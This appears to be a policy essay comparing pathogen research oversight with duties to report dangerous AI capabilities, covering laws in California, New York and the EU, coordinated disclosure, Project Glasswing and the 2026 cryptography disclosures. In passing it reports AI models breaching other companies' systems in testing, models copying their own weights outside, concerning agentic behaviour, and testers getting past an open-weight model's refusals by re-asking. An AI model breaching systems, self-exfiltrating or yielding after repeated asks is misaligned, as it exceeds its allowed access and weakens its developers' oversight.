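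The first category of critical safety incident leaves out most thefts of model weights. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's weights and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report the theft to California as a critical safety incident. The select agent rules, by contrast, require immediate notice of any loss. A report of stolen weights is useful because it gives early warning, and that warning is lost if the company has to report only after someone is hurt.

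New York's legislature originally chose a broader trigger for reporting. The bill it passed in June 2025 would have required a report on stolen or escaped weights if the event provided evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after she and legislators agreed to amend it in 2026. The amendments brought it much closer to California's law and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline, so its officials should hear about many incidents well before California's do.

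The European code treats stolen model weights more like a missing pathogen. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights or a model copying its own weights to outside systems. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. Fines can reach 3 percent of annual revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

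Accidents in 2026 show why it matters which incidents a law requires developers to report. In August, Nolan reported that Meta had become the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. California's definition of a reportable incident excludes such a breach if it injures nobody, causes no catastrophic damage and involves no deception of the developer. The companies disclosed these breaches anyway, but a reporting law is needed mainly for incidents that a company would prefer to keep quiet.

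The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and some members of Congress want a single federal standard to replace them. If that standard did not require developers to report, the United States would lose its only compulsory reports.

### A dangerous capability that has harmed nobody

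Suppose a company discovers that an AI model used only by its own engineers can break into well-defended computer systems, but nobody has misused it. A federally funded biologist with a comparably dangerous result would have 24 hours to report it.

The company has no such deadline anywhere. Under Executive Order 14409, it may invite the NSA to test the model, or it may tell nobody. Developers sometimes tell the government voluntarily, as Anthropic and OpenAI did before announcing weaknesses in widely used cryptography on December 5, 2026. Under California law, the discovery is not a critical safety incident. But developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer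 chooses. Officials might therefore learn of the February discovery in the spring if the company had assessed the risk and thought it might be catastrophic.

The company must disclose more when it releases the model. California requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments by the release, though they may omit sensitive details if necessary. The European code calls for a fuller, confidential Model Report, which the developer normally sends to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the European market. Neither document is due if the company keeps the model for internal use.

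Europe comes closest to a general duty to report dangerous capabilities discovered once a model is on the market. A signatory to the EU's code of practice must update its Model Report if it has reason to believe that its original reasons for accepting the model's risks no longer hold, and a newly discovered ability could give it such a reason. It must send the update to the AI Office within five business days of finishing it, but the only deadline for finishing it is a "reasonable" time. The developer also decides whether the discovery is serious enough to require an update, just as scientists have discretion when they assess their own experiments.

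A developer can therefore find a dangerous capability in an unreleased model without having to report it immediately to any of these governments. A practical argument for requiring incident reports first is that an injury is easier to recognise than a capability, and a law that required notice of every worrying test result would produce many useless reports. But starting with incidents makes officials wait for harm that an early warning might have prevented.

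California's law protects employees responsible for assessing safety if they tell federal authorities or the state attorney general about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if their employer has not reported it. Governments could learn about a dangerous capability this way before anyone is hurt, but only if an employee decides to report it, which may put their career at risk.

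### Coordinated disclosure: from finder to defender

Most proposals for filling the gap borrow from other industries. Coordinated disclosure, for example, comes from software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and waits for a fix before publishing. In 2024 a group of AI policy researchers adapted the practice to dangerous AI capabilities after interviewing 66 experts in government, industry, universities and civil society.

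The process has three roles. A finder discovers a dangerous capability. The finder is usually the developer, but can also be a contractor, an independent researcher or a government tester. The finder reports to a coordinator, preferably a federal office set up by Congress, which sorts the reports by urgency. The coordinator passes the serious ones to defenders, who can do something about the danger. Defenders include government agencies, other AI companies and businesses such as suppliers of synthetic DNA. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes public.

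The researchers identified four gaps that would prevent the process from working in the United States of 2024:

- **Evaluation.** Tests missed some of the risks that experts worried about, and nobody had agreed on which capabilities were dangerous. A test designed for one company's model might not work on another's.
- **Reporting.** Companies feared that officials would leak trade secrets. Testers could even break the law by confirming a result, for example if a model worked out classified nuclear information. Many employees had also signed agreements not to talk.
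- **Coordination.** No federal office had the task of collecting reports and passing them on. The Bureau of Industry and Security received some under the 2023 order but was not well placed to share them widely.
- **Defence.** Health and cybersecurity agencies could respond to threats in their own fields, but no agency was clearly responsible for a model that deceived people or acted on its own.

One hypothetical scenario shows how the system should work. Partway through training, a developer finds that its model can detect and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure without human help. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA confirms the result and informs the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer tightens security around the model's weights and restricts what the model may do once released. Agencies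 and the developer then use the model to find weaknesses in several industries so that operators can fix them. A year later, a hostile country builds a model with similar abilities, but its attacks have little effect because operators have already fixed the major flaws.

The story ends well because the defenders have a whole year to act and because the same ability serves both attack and defence. Operators can close a software flaw with an update, and the finder can then publish safely. Biological dangers can rarely be fixed so completely. Nobody could have protected the human population from Fouchier's virus within a year, and a developer cannot issue an update that protects everyone from a model that helps people grow pathogens. In such cases, the coordinator would mostly be gaining time for slower measures such as vaccines, screening of DNA orders and tighter control of the model.

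Even so, the proposal would provide the channel for limited sharing that the NSABB lacked in 2012. A coordinator with secure communications and a list of approved defenders could have that channel ready before an emergency.

Part of this system now exists for software flaws. Executive Order 14409 called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery and repair of vulnerabilities, and Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes the group that the administration launched in July to bring AI developers together with operators of essential services. The group shares the flaws that models find, but developers are still not required to tell a coordinator when a model becomes unusually good at finding flaws or at helping with a biological attack.

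### Kolt and colleagues' reporting categories

Coordinated disclosure is mainly for urgent discoveries, but Kolt and colleagues propose more regular reporting. They divide the information into three categories and decide separately who should receive each.

The first category covers development and deployment, including current and upcoming training runs. This information would go only to governments, because competitors could benefit from it. The second covers risks and harms: test results, incidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities. The third covers technical and organisational safeguards. Information in the last two categories would also go to other developers and independent experts in universities and civil society.

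Kolt and colleagues would therefore have companies report a dangerous capability even if it had harmed nobody. Including near misses would also cover events like the 2026 test breaches. They accept that the categories overlap. For example, a method for controlling a model's behaviour is a safeguard that others should copy, but it may also make the model more capable and so be a trade secret.

Other developers would receive information only if they contributed some themselves. This reciprocity gives companies a reason to join and prevents free-riding. But a company outside the system might be about to create the same danger without knowing it, so a government might do better to send urgent safety warnings to every developer that could be affected, whether or not it had contributed.

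Kolt and colleagues want any agency that receives reports from AI developers to have good information security, technical skill, the resources and authority to act, and independence. CAISI has technical staff, but no law establishes its role, and it now answers informally to the White House. The NSA can protect secrets and test cyber capabilities, but it also spies on foreign computer networks, so it may sometimes want to use a newly discovered flaw rather than have it repaired. No single American agency clearly meets all four conditions, which is a reason to send reports to more than one.

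### The biological system and its AI counterparts

The table compares the main parts of American biological oversight with the nearest arrangements for AI in December 2026.

| Biological oversight | Nearest AI counterpart | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lists and definitions of dangerous research | Compute thresholds in California and Europe; classified US cyber benchmark | No public US definition of a reportable capability |
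| Attestation before federal funding | European notice of models above 10²⁵ operations | No US notice of planned training since January 2025 |
| Institutional review entity | Company safety teams; controls promised in the September 2026 accord | No federal duty to have a review committee |
| Notice of unexpected results within 24 hours | Quarterly summaries in California; updated Model Reports in Europe | No fixed deadline for reporting a new capability |
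| Federal review board | NSA and CAISSI testing | Voluntary, and unable to delay a release |
| Ban on federal funding of the most dangerous work | European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model | No equivalent federal power under the 2026 order |
| Registration of laboratories and vetting of staff | Security measures that companies choose, or promise under the European code | No US register of who holds the weights of powerful models |
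| Immediate report of theft, loss or release | Five-day report of serious breaches under the European code | California's duty to report a theft of weights depends on death or injury |
| Report by a laboratory that finds an agent unexpectedly | Voluntary reports by outside researchers | No duty to report, and no general protection for those who do |
| Random audits of negative attestations | Audits promised in the September 2026 accord | No federal audit of a developer's claim that a model is safe |
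| Loss of funding, fines or prosecution | Fines in California and Europe, and in New York from 2027 | No federal penalty for keeping a dangerous capability secret |

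## AI discoveries disclosed to governments before the public

AI companies have no federal duty to report, so they have decided for themselves whom to warn first. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model from general release and gave it to selected organisations so they could repair their software. Later that year Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and told the US government before the public.

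### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, selected organisations could use the model to secure their software before attackers had a comparable tool. The NSABB had wanted a similarly limited release of the H5N1 methods, but nobody could set one up in time. Anthropic's task was easier because a company can keep a model's weights while partners use it over the internet, and can later withdraw their access, which is impossible once a scientist has read a method.

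The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence about the model in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, or turn them into working attacks, and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding flaws. Attackers need working exploits, while defenders mainly need to know where the flaws are, so this evidence supports the decision to restrict the model better than it supports hopes of a great advance in defence.

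If other developers kept to the earlier trend, they would have reached the same level around November, giving defenders roughly seven months of warning. Anthropic itself released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on June 9, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Repairs went much more slowly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports a count by the security firm VulnCheck of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of AI discoveries. VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4 percent of the total had been fixed. If the reports and repairs were spread evenly over the seven months from April, maintainers received about 730 reports a month and completed about 31 repairs. At those rates, another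 month of secrecy would have allowed about 31 more repairs while the backlog grew by about 700.

The ledger may lag behind the repairs, and a total doesn't show how many of the open flaws are serious. If maintainers fixed the worst flaws first, the early warning did more good than the 4 percent suggests. But a repair protects nobody until users install it. In August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) names hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets.

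OpenAI has since staged a release in a similar way. In September it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such delays are more useful if someone also funds the repairs. A government that receives these reports needs staff who can identify the urgent flaws, and maintainers need help fixing them.

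### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

Encryption scrambles information using mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a key. Engineers are gradually replacing many of today's methods with post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand future quantum computers. In 2026, AI models helped find weaknesses in both the older and the newer methods.

Anthropic published some of these results. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use. On November 30, Anthropic published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards. The papers included a theoretical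 attack that needs a quantum computer nobody has built.

The companies kept a different discovery from the public because it concerned cryptography in use. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that they had been in private talks with the administration since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

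On December 2, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office gave the public its first official notice. In a joint statement quoted in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), they said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

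Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and that the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

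On December 5 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. The companies consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, did not affect the US post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

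Until then, the public had little information. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes online fears that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is responsible for civilian cryptography standards, posted one short statement late on December 3. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that NIST did not link to the statement from its home page or news pages. Officials could have avoided some of the confusion, without helping an attacker, by saying on December 2 that the secret discovery was separate from the lattice papers.

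### The request to pause the research

On December 3, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026).

In a Reuters story published by Geo News on December 7, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two anonymous sources said that Google had also paused, and one said that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October. The NSA was also considering rules that would let it see significant findings first, require security clearances for sensitive work and limit the ability of commercial AI users to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. VandeHei,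 however, found it unclear whether every company had complied with the pause, and the joint statement of December 5 did not mention one.

The flu researchers who paused their work in January 2012 announced the pause themselves, under their own names. Even with that publicity, it lasted a year. The cryptography pause became public through leaks, so outside scientists cannot tell exactly what has stopped or what would allow it to resume.

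Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supports caution about disclosing discoveries but not limits on research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, because defenders may need time to respond to a discovery. The article opposes slowing the research itself because people come to trust encryption methods when experts try and fail to break them, and because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. It discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

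Her argument is strongest if foreign researchers are close behind. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right and the gap is the same in cryptography, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The US government tried to control advanced encryption programs in the 1990s and eventually failed.

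The NSA's side also has a serious argument. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Some of the damage would be permanent, because switching to a better encryption method protects future messages but not copies already stored. According to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), the NSA has revealed that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

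These points justify a short pause while the companies secure what they have found. They are a weaker argument for an open-ended pause, because American researchers would stop learning which other algorithms are weak while foreign researchers could continue.

### The comparison with H5N1

| | H5N1, 2011–2012 | Cryptography, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who found it | Two academic laboratories with NIH funding | Two AI companies testing their own models |
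| Who heard first | A conference audience and journal editors, then officials | The US government, then Britain through classified channels |
| Who decided on release | Authors and journals, after NSABB advice; the Dutch government also required a permit | The companies, in close consultation with the US government |
| Was limited sharing possible? | No system was ready | Yes, at least between allied governments |
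| Could others repeat it? | Yes, with the right laboratory and skills | Probably, with a model of similar ability |
| What could outside experts check? | Advisers read the manuscripts, and journals later printed the methods | Almost nothing about the discovery itself |

The companies told officials while they still controlled the information, whereas Fouchier had already spoken about his result in public.

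The American government also seems to have had more influence over release in 2026 than in 2012, when HHS could only ask the journals for restraint. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government had decided, correctly in his view, that it gets to determine "who sees what when" in cryptography. The NSABB published its reasons and its 12 to 6 vote, but there is no comparable record for the cryptography decision, so the public cannot know whether any official or company argued for releasing more.

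Limited sharing worked better partly because the United States and Britain already had a secure channel for secrets and most defenders did not need the dangerous details. A bank can switch to a post-quantum standard without knowing how someone would attack the old one, whereas Fouchier's plan for early warning required health workers to know which changes in the virus to look for. Switching still takes years. Britain wants organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, and it did not change that date after the discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

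Academic cryptographers fared worse. Soghoian understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers could even be barred from reading their own work if it were classified. The NSABB had a milder version of this problem in 2012, when foreign experts needed special licences to read the revised flu papers.

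Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could too, though it is unclear from the joint statement whether the two found the same ones. Even without details, a rival now knows there is something to find. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and thought it would remain a concern for national security agencies. That makes secrecy more useful against criminals than against the foreign governments that worry the NSA.

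Outside experts have little evidence to examine. Britain's confirmation adds some support, but the National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the country's eavesdropping agency, and it learned of the discovery from the Americans. According to CyberScoop, nobody has said publicly whether the weaknesses only undermine some mathematical assumptions or completely break the affected methods.

A complete break would be fairly easy to prove. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can run the code for the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers secret keys. A partial speed-up like the AES attack is harder to check. A computer can verify a proof, but experts often still have to judge whether the theorem describes the attack correctly. If the secret discovery is a practical break, the companies could let a few independent cryptographers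 set a challenge, such as recovering a secret key, and publish only their verdict. To judge a partial weakness, the experts would probably need to see the method.

### The NSA's two roles

The NSA spies as well as defends, so if it had a right to see every discovery first, it could exploit weaknesses in widely used encryption before anyone else could repair them or switch to something stronger. Soghoian writes that much of the cryptography community views the NSA as a malicious actor, though he also calls the agency the most useful source of technical information in this case.

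The main reply comes from VandeHei, who argues that no other federal agency has the skills and staff both to test the most capable models and to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. The NSA's conduct in December supports this. It issued its public warning sooner than the companies expected and told operators to replace vulnerable cryptography, which would make the weaknesses less useful for spying. No public evidence shows that the agency exploited the weaknesses during the months of private talks, but outsiders cannot check.

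The NSA's expertise justifies including it, but not letting it decide alone when everyone else learns of a weakness. The AI testing centre also received the companies' reports, and CISA joined the public warning. A reporting law could require such sharing. It could also require an official outside the NSA to approve any delay in warning defenders and to give reasons that Congress could review in secret.

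The NSA's influence may extend well beyond cryptography. Executive Order 14409 lets developers decide whether to release a model, but VandeHei reports that the agency sometimes slows the release of models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei considers the government's approach to encryption smart and proactive, but officials have not said which models they stopped or why, so other developers cannot learn from those decisions what counts as too dangerous.

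## Where the comparison between pathogens and AI models fails

Some researchers who know both fields think biology's experience applies well to AI. Pannu and colleagues see a "ready parallel" between risky laboratory research and AI models trained on biological data, because such models are meant to speed up or replace slow laboratory work that scientists now do. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping group, draws four lessons from decades of American research oversight. Rules should leave little room for local judgement, and a neutral body should enforce them. Scientists should get a decision by a guaranteed date, with a chance to appeal. Private laboratories should follow the same rules as government-funded ones.

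These lessons are about institutions, so they would hold even if AI models had nothing in common with viruses. The comparison is weaker where it depends on features of the hazard itself, such as how early people can foresee it and what they can do about it afterwards.

### Foresight

A scientist who applies for a grant has to explain what the experiment is for, and reviewers can refuse it before it begins. But AI developers often learn what a general model can do only after training it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) notes that Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, and that Anthropic did not train the model for that task. A reviewer reading the plan for that training run would probably have seen only an attempt to build a better general-purpose model.

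Testing a finished model can also miss concerning behaviour. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, draws on Anthropic's own documents about the model. It reports that Anthropic acknowledged the most concerning behaviour emerged only during monitored use by its own staff. Anthropic has added a 24-hour review before it lets a model work more widely as an agent inside the company.

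Biological research also produces unexpected results. The mousepox researchers were trying to make a contraceptive for mice, and Fouchier's success surprised his own team. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) mentions stories of scientists who got an unexpected and possibly dangerous result, destroyed their virus stocks and never published. But another group at the mousepox researchers' own institution thought the mousepox result was predictable. How much can be foreseen therefore depends partly on who reviews the research plan.

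The plan for a training run can also be reviewed. The European Union already requires notice based on computing power, but the choice of data may reveal more about what a model will be able to do. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Bloomfield and colleagues recount that the model then did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. When some of them later trained it on such viruses, it became better at predicting which variants of the Covid-19 virus would escape immunity. Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting new pathogen data into five levels. Most data would stay unrestricted, and the tightest controls would apply to data on changes that make a potential pandemic virus more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity.

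This would suit a specialised biological model but would do less for a general one, because the training that makes a model good at finding flaws in code also makes it useful to programmers. Even in biology, some models predict how well a virus will thrive from genetic sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they may have to revise their scheme if that approach works widely.

Review of plans is therefore useful mainly for biological models, while the duty to report unexpected results is useful for all models. That duty matters more for AI than for biology because developers discover so much about their models late. It should apply throughout a company's internal use of a model as well as during the tests before release.

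### Generality

A pathogen infects certain hosts, spreads by certain routes and resists certain drugs. A language model can write software, draft contracts and explain virology, and its developer sells all these abilities as one product.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis, who favour borrowing the DURC framework, accept that the breadth of a model's uses makes its risks less predictable than those of other digital systems. This breadth also makes the benefits harder to weigh. The P3CO reviewers could ask what a flu experiment was for, but Sam Altman has admitted that OpenAI did not develop its technology to solve a particular problem. A panel cannot list every benefit of such a product, and blocking its release would also block its harmless uses.

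Testing a model for many dangerous abilities also produces more false alarms. Suppose a developer runs 50 independent tests on a harmless model, and each test wrongly signals danger one time in 20. The model would set off 2.5 alarms on average, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. If the developer had to confirm each alarm with a second independent test before reporting it, the average number of false reports would fall to 50 × 0.05² = 0.125, or one for every eight harmless models. But the second test would also miss some real dangers, so regulators might do better to keep the list of tests short.

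A report can cover just one of a model's many abilities. A finding that a model helps novices grow viruses is about as specific as a finding that a virus resists a drug. Developers can also act on a single ability. Pannu and colleagues list several methods under consideration, including leaving dangerous data out of training, removing knowledge afterwards and limiting access to certain users. Virologists have no equivalent, and Fouchier could not have limited his virus's ability to spread through the air to the laboratories of vaccine researchers.

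Suppressing a dangerous ability in an AI model works best when honest users rarely need that ability. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that broadly suppressing knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons could hold back medicine and defensive research. In computer security, engineers and attackers use the same skill to find flaws.

A short list of dangerous effects still makes sense for AI, but P3CO's central question, whether the benefits justify the risks, does not make sense for a whole model. Officials would learn more by asking what safeguards a particular ability needs.

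### Copying and access

Anyone who wanted to repeat the work in Fouchier's paper still needed a laboratory, animals and a lot of practice. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes such hands-on skill, which scientists seldom write down, as historically one of the main safeguards against catastrophic misuse. By contrast, someone who downloads a model's weights gets the ability itself rather than a description of how to reproduce it.

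Using that ability can be cheap. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models with published weights on a simulated attack against a company network. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it estimated that one long attempt cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Neither sum paid for a complete attack, since GLM-5.2 typically stalled after about 11 of the 32 steps. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused shorter tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. Once a developer has published the weights, it can no longer monitor or ban users.

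The contrast between biology and AI is shrinking. Lewis and colleagues argue that biological information is increasingly a greater security concern than the organisms themselves, and the horsepox team built its virus from DNA it ordered from a supplier. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) therefore calls for controls along the whole path from digital design to physical organism, including checks on customers, screening of the sequences they order, and oversight of the benchtop machines that make DNA. AI is also supplying some of the skill that people lack. The International AI Safety Report 2026, cited in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, concluded that general-purpose models can give laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments relevant to biological and chemical weapons.

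Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of scarce chips, so few organisations can do it, but this limits only who can make the model. Each new user of a dangerous virus has to make it again or obtain a sample, whereas only the first developer has to pay to train a model that others can copy.

How well the precedent applies depends on what the model helps people do. Someone who uses a model's advice to build a virus still has to obtain DNA and work in a laboratory, and a supplier can refuse the order. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* warns, however, that screening orders against known sequences could miss a newly designed threat. A cyberattack requires no such physical step, so once the weights of a capable model are public, controls like the select agent rules cannot contain the capability.

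### Defence

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that generated text, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Its critics also borrowed from software security, arguing that attackers could build such a model anyway and that defenders needed one to study. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile.

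In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether arguments from software security apply to AI. They argue that publication helps attackers who can use the knowledge but could not have found it themselves, a range of ability they call the "Goldilocks zone". Publication helps defenders if they did not already have the knowledge and it leads more people to work on a solution, provided that an effective solution exists and people can adopt it at a reasonable cost.

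Software flaws usually meet these conditions, because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Flaws in mechanical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Viruses vary, because some are very hard to vaccinate against. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, since knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

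Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to fix than software flaws because it often exploits social habits. Criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice by phone, and no update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publication does in software security. They considered only the effects on security, so a paper that made misuse worse might still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

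Since 2020, AI models have become good at finding software flaws, so one of the main AI dangers is now in the field where defence works best. Mosk compared technology firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the Chinese firms, and vendors took no longer to fix reported flaws. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 percent before the launch.

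That share fell because firms disclosed more flaws while attackers exploited the same number. The results are therefore better evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers than that attacks became rarer. They do not necessarily conflict with VulnCheck's finding that maintainers had fixed only about 4 percent of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger, because Mosk counts flaws that are already public, which vendors usually announce together with a fix. A backlog of private reports would not appear in the data. The study also does not show whether users installed the patches.

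Even software defence takes time. Mosk cites research on flaws that attackers were already exploiting when the attacks were discovered. These flaws stayed unpatched for a median of nine days and an average of 34, so a minority must have stayed unpatched for far longer. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) adds that AI agents can now find the same flaw independently and cheaply, which erodes the head start that private disclosure used to give defenders. It proposes restoring it by giving defenders a stronger model before its general release, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

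For biology, the change since 2020 is less encouraging. A published method used to help mainly people with the training to follow it. If a model can explain the method and correct a beginner's mistakes, less skilled people could also use it to cause harm. Vaccines also still take far longer to develop than software patches. Both points strengthen the case for caution about publishing biological research.

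Secrecy can hurt defence too. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin and said that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. They asked to withhold its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because it believed that nobody had yet developed an antitoxin that worked. According to Lewis and colleagues, this severely limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received the bacteria, their results contradicted the claim about antitoxins. A secret AI capability report could be wrong in the same way, so whoever receives it should have a second team repeat the test, even if nobody publishes the result.

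### Setting

The H5N1 dispute was about persuading scientists to publish less. Lewis and colleagues point out that funders increasingly require researchers to share their data, and that universities rarely grant tenure for papers that researchers chose not to publish. But AI companies want to protect trade secrets, beat rivals and reassure investors, so a government has more reason to worry about what they leave out.

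A company may still have commercial reasons to announce an impressive ability and say little about an embarrassing one. Anthropic has promised to publish more of what it learns about its models' behaviour, with "clear criteria for what we report and when we report it". That should make its reports more consistent, but the company will write the criteria itself and could change them.

Biological research is less public than this contrast suggests. A private company paid for the horsepox work, and *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* notes that small private laboratories, contract research firms and do-it-yourself biologists may work outside institutional oversight. Public funders can have conflicts of interest too. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise the NIH's role in overseeing research it funds, and think self-regulation from start to finish is probably unsuitable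 for AI models trained on pathogen data.

When a grant has one lead scientist, it is mostly clear who is responsible for the research. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that responsibility is harder to assign for an AI model, because one company may design it, another may add controls or plug-ins, and a third may build a product on it. They would divide responsibility among everyone in this chain. Under that approach, a customer who discovers a dangerous ability should have a duty to report it, even if the original developer never saw it.

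The select agent rules impose reporting duties even on companies that need no grants. Commercial secrecy therefore does not rule out a legal duty to report, though it is a reason to keep the contents of reports confidential. AI companies would probably need stronger guarantees than university biologists do that officials will not pass their methods to competitors.

### Pace and number

Landmark cases in biology came years apart: mousepox in 2001, the 1918 flu virus in 2005 and H5N1 in 2011. By contrast, Anthropic released three versions of Claude Opus within 16 weeks, on February 5, April 16 and May 28, 2026.

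Other developers soon publish the weights of comparable models. AISI has measured this delay. Barry also measured it for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, as did Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

| Source | Open-weight model | Measure | Time behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
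| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Model scores | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | Model scores | 177 days |

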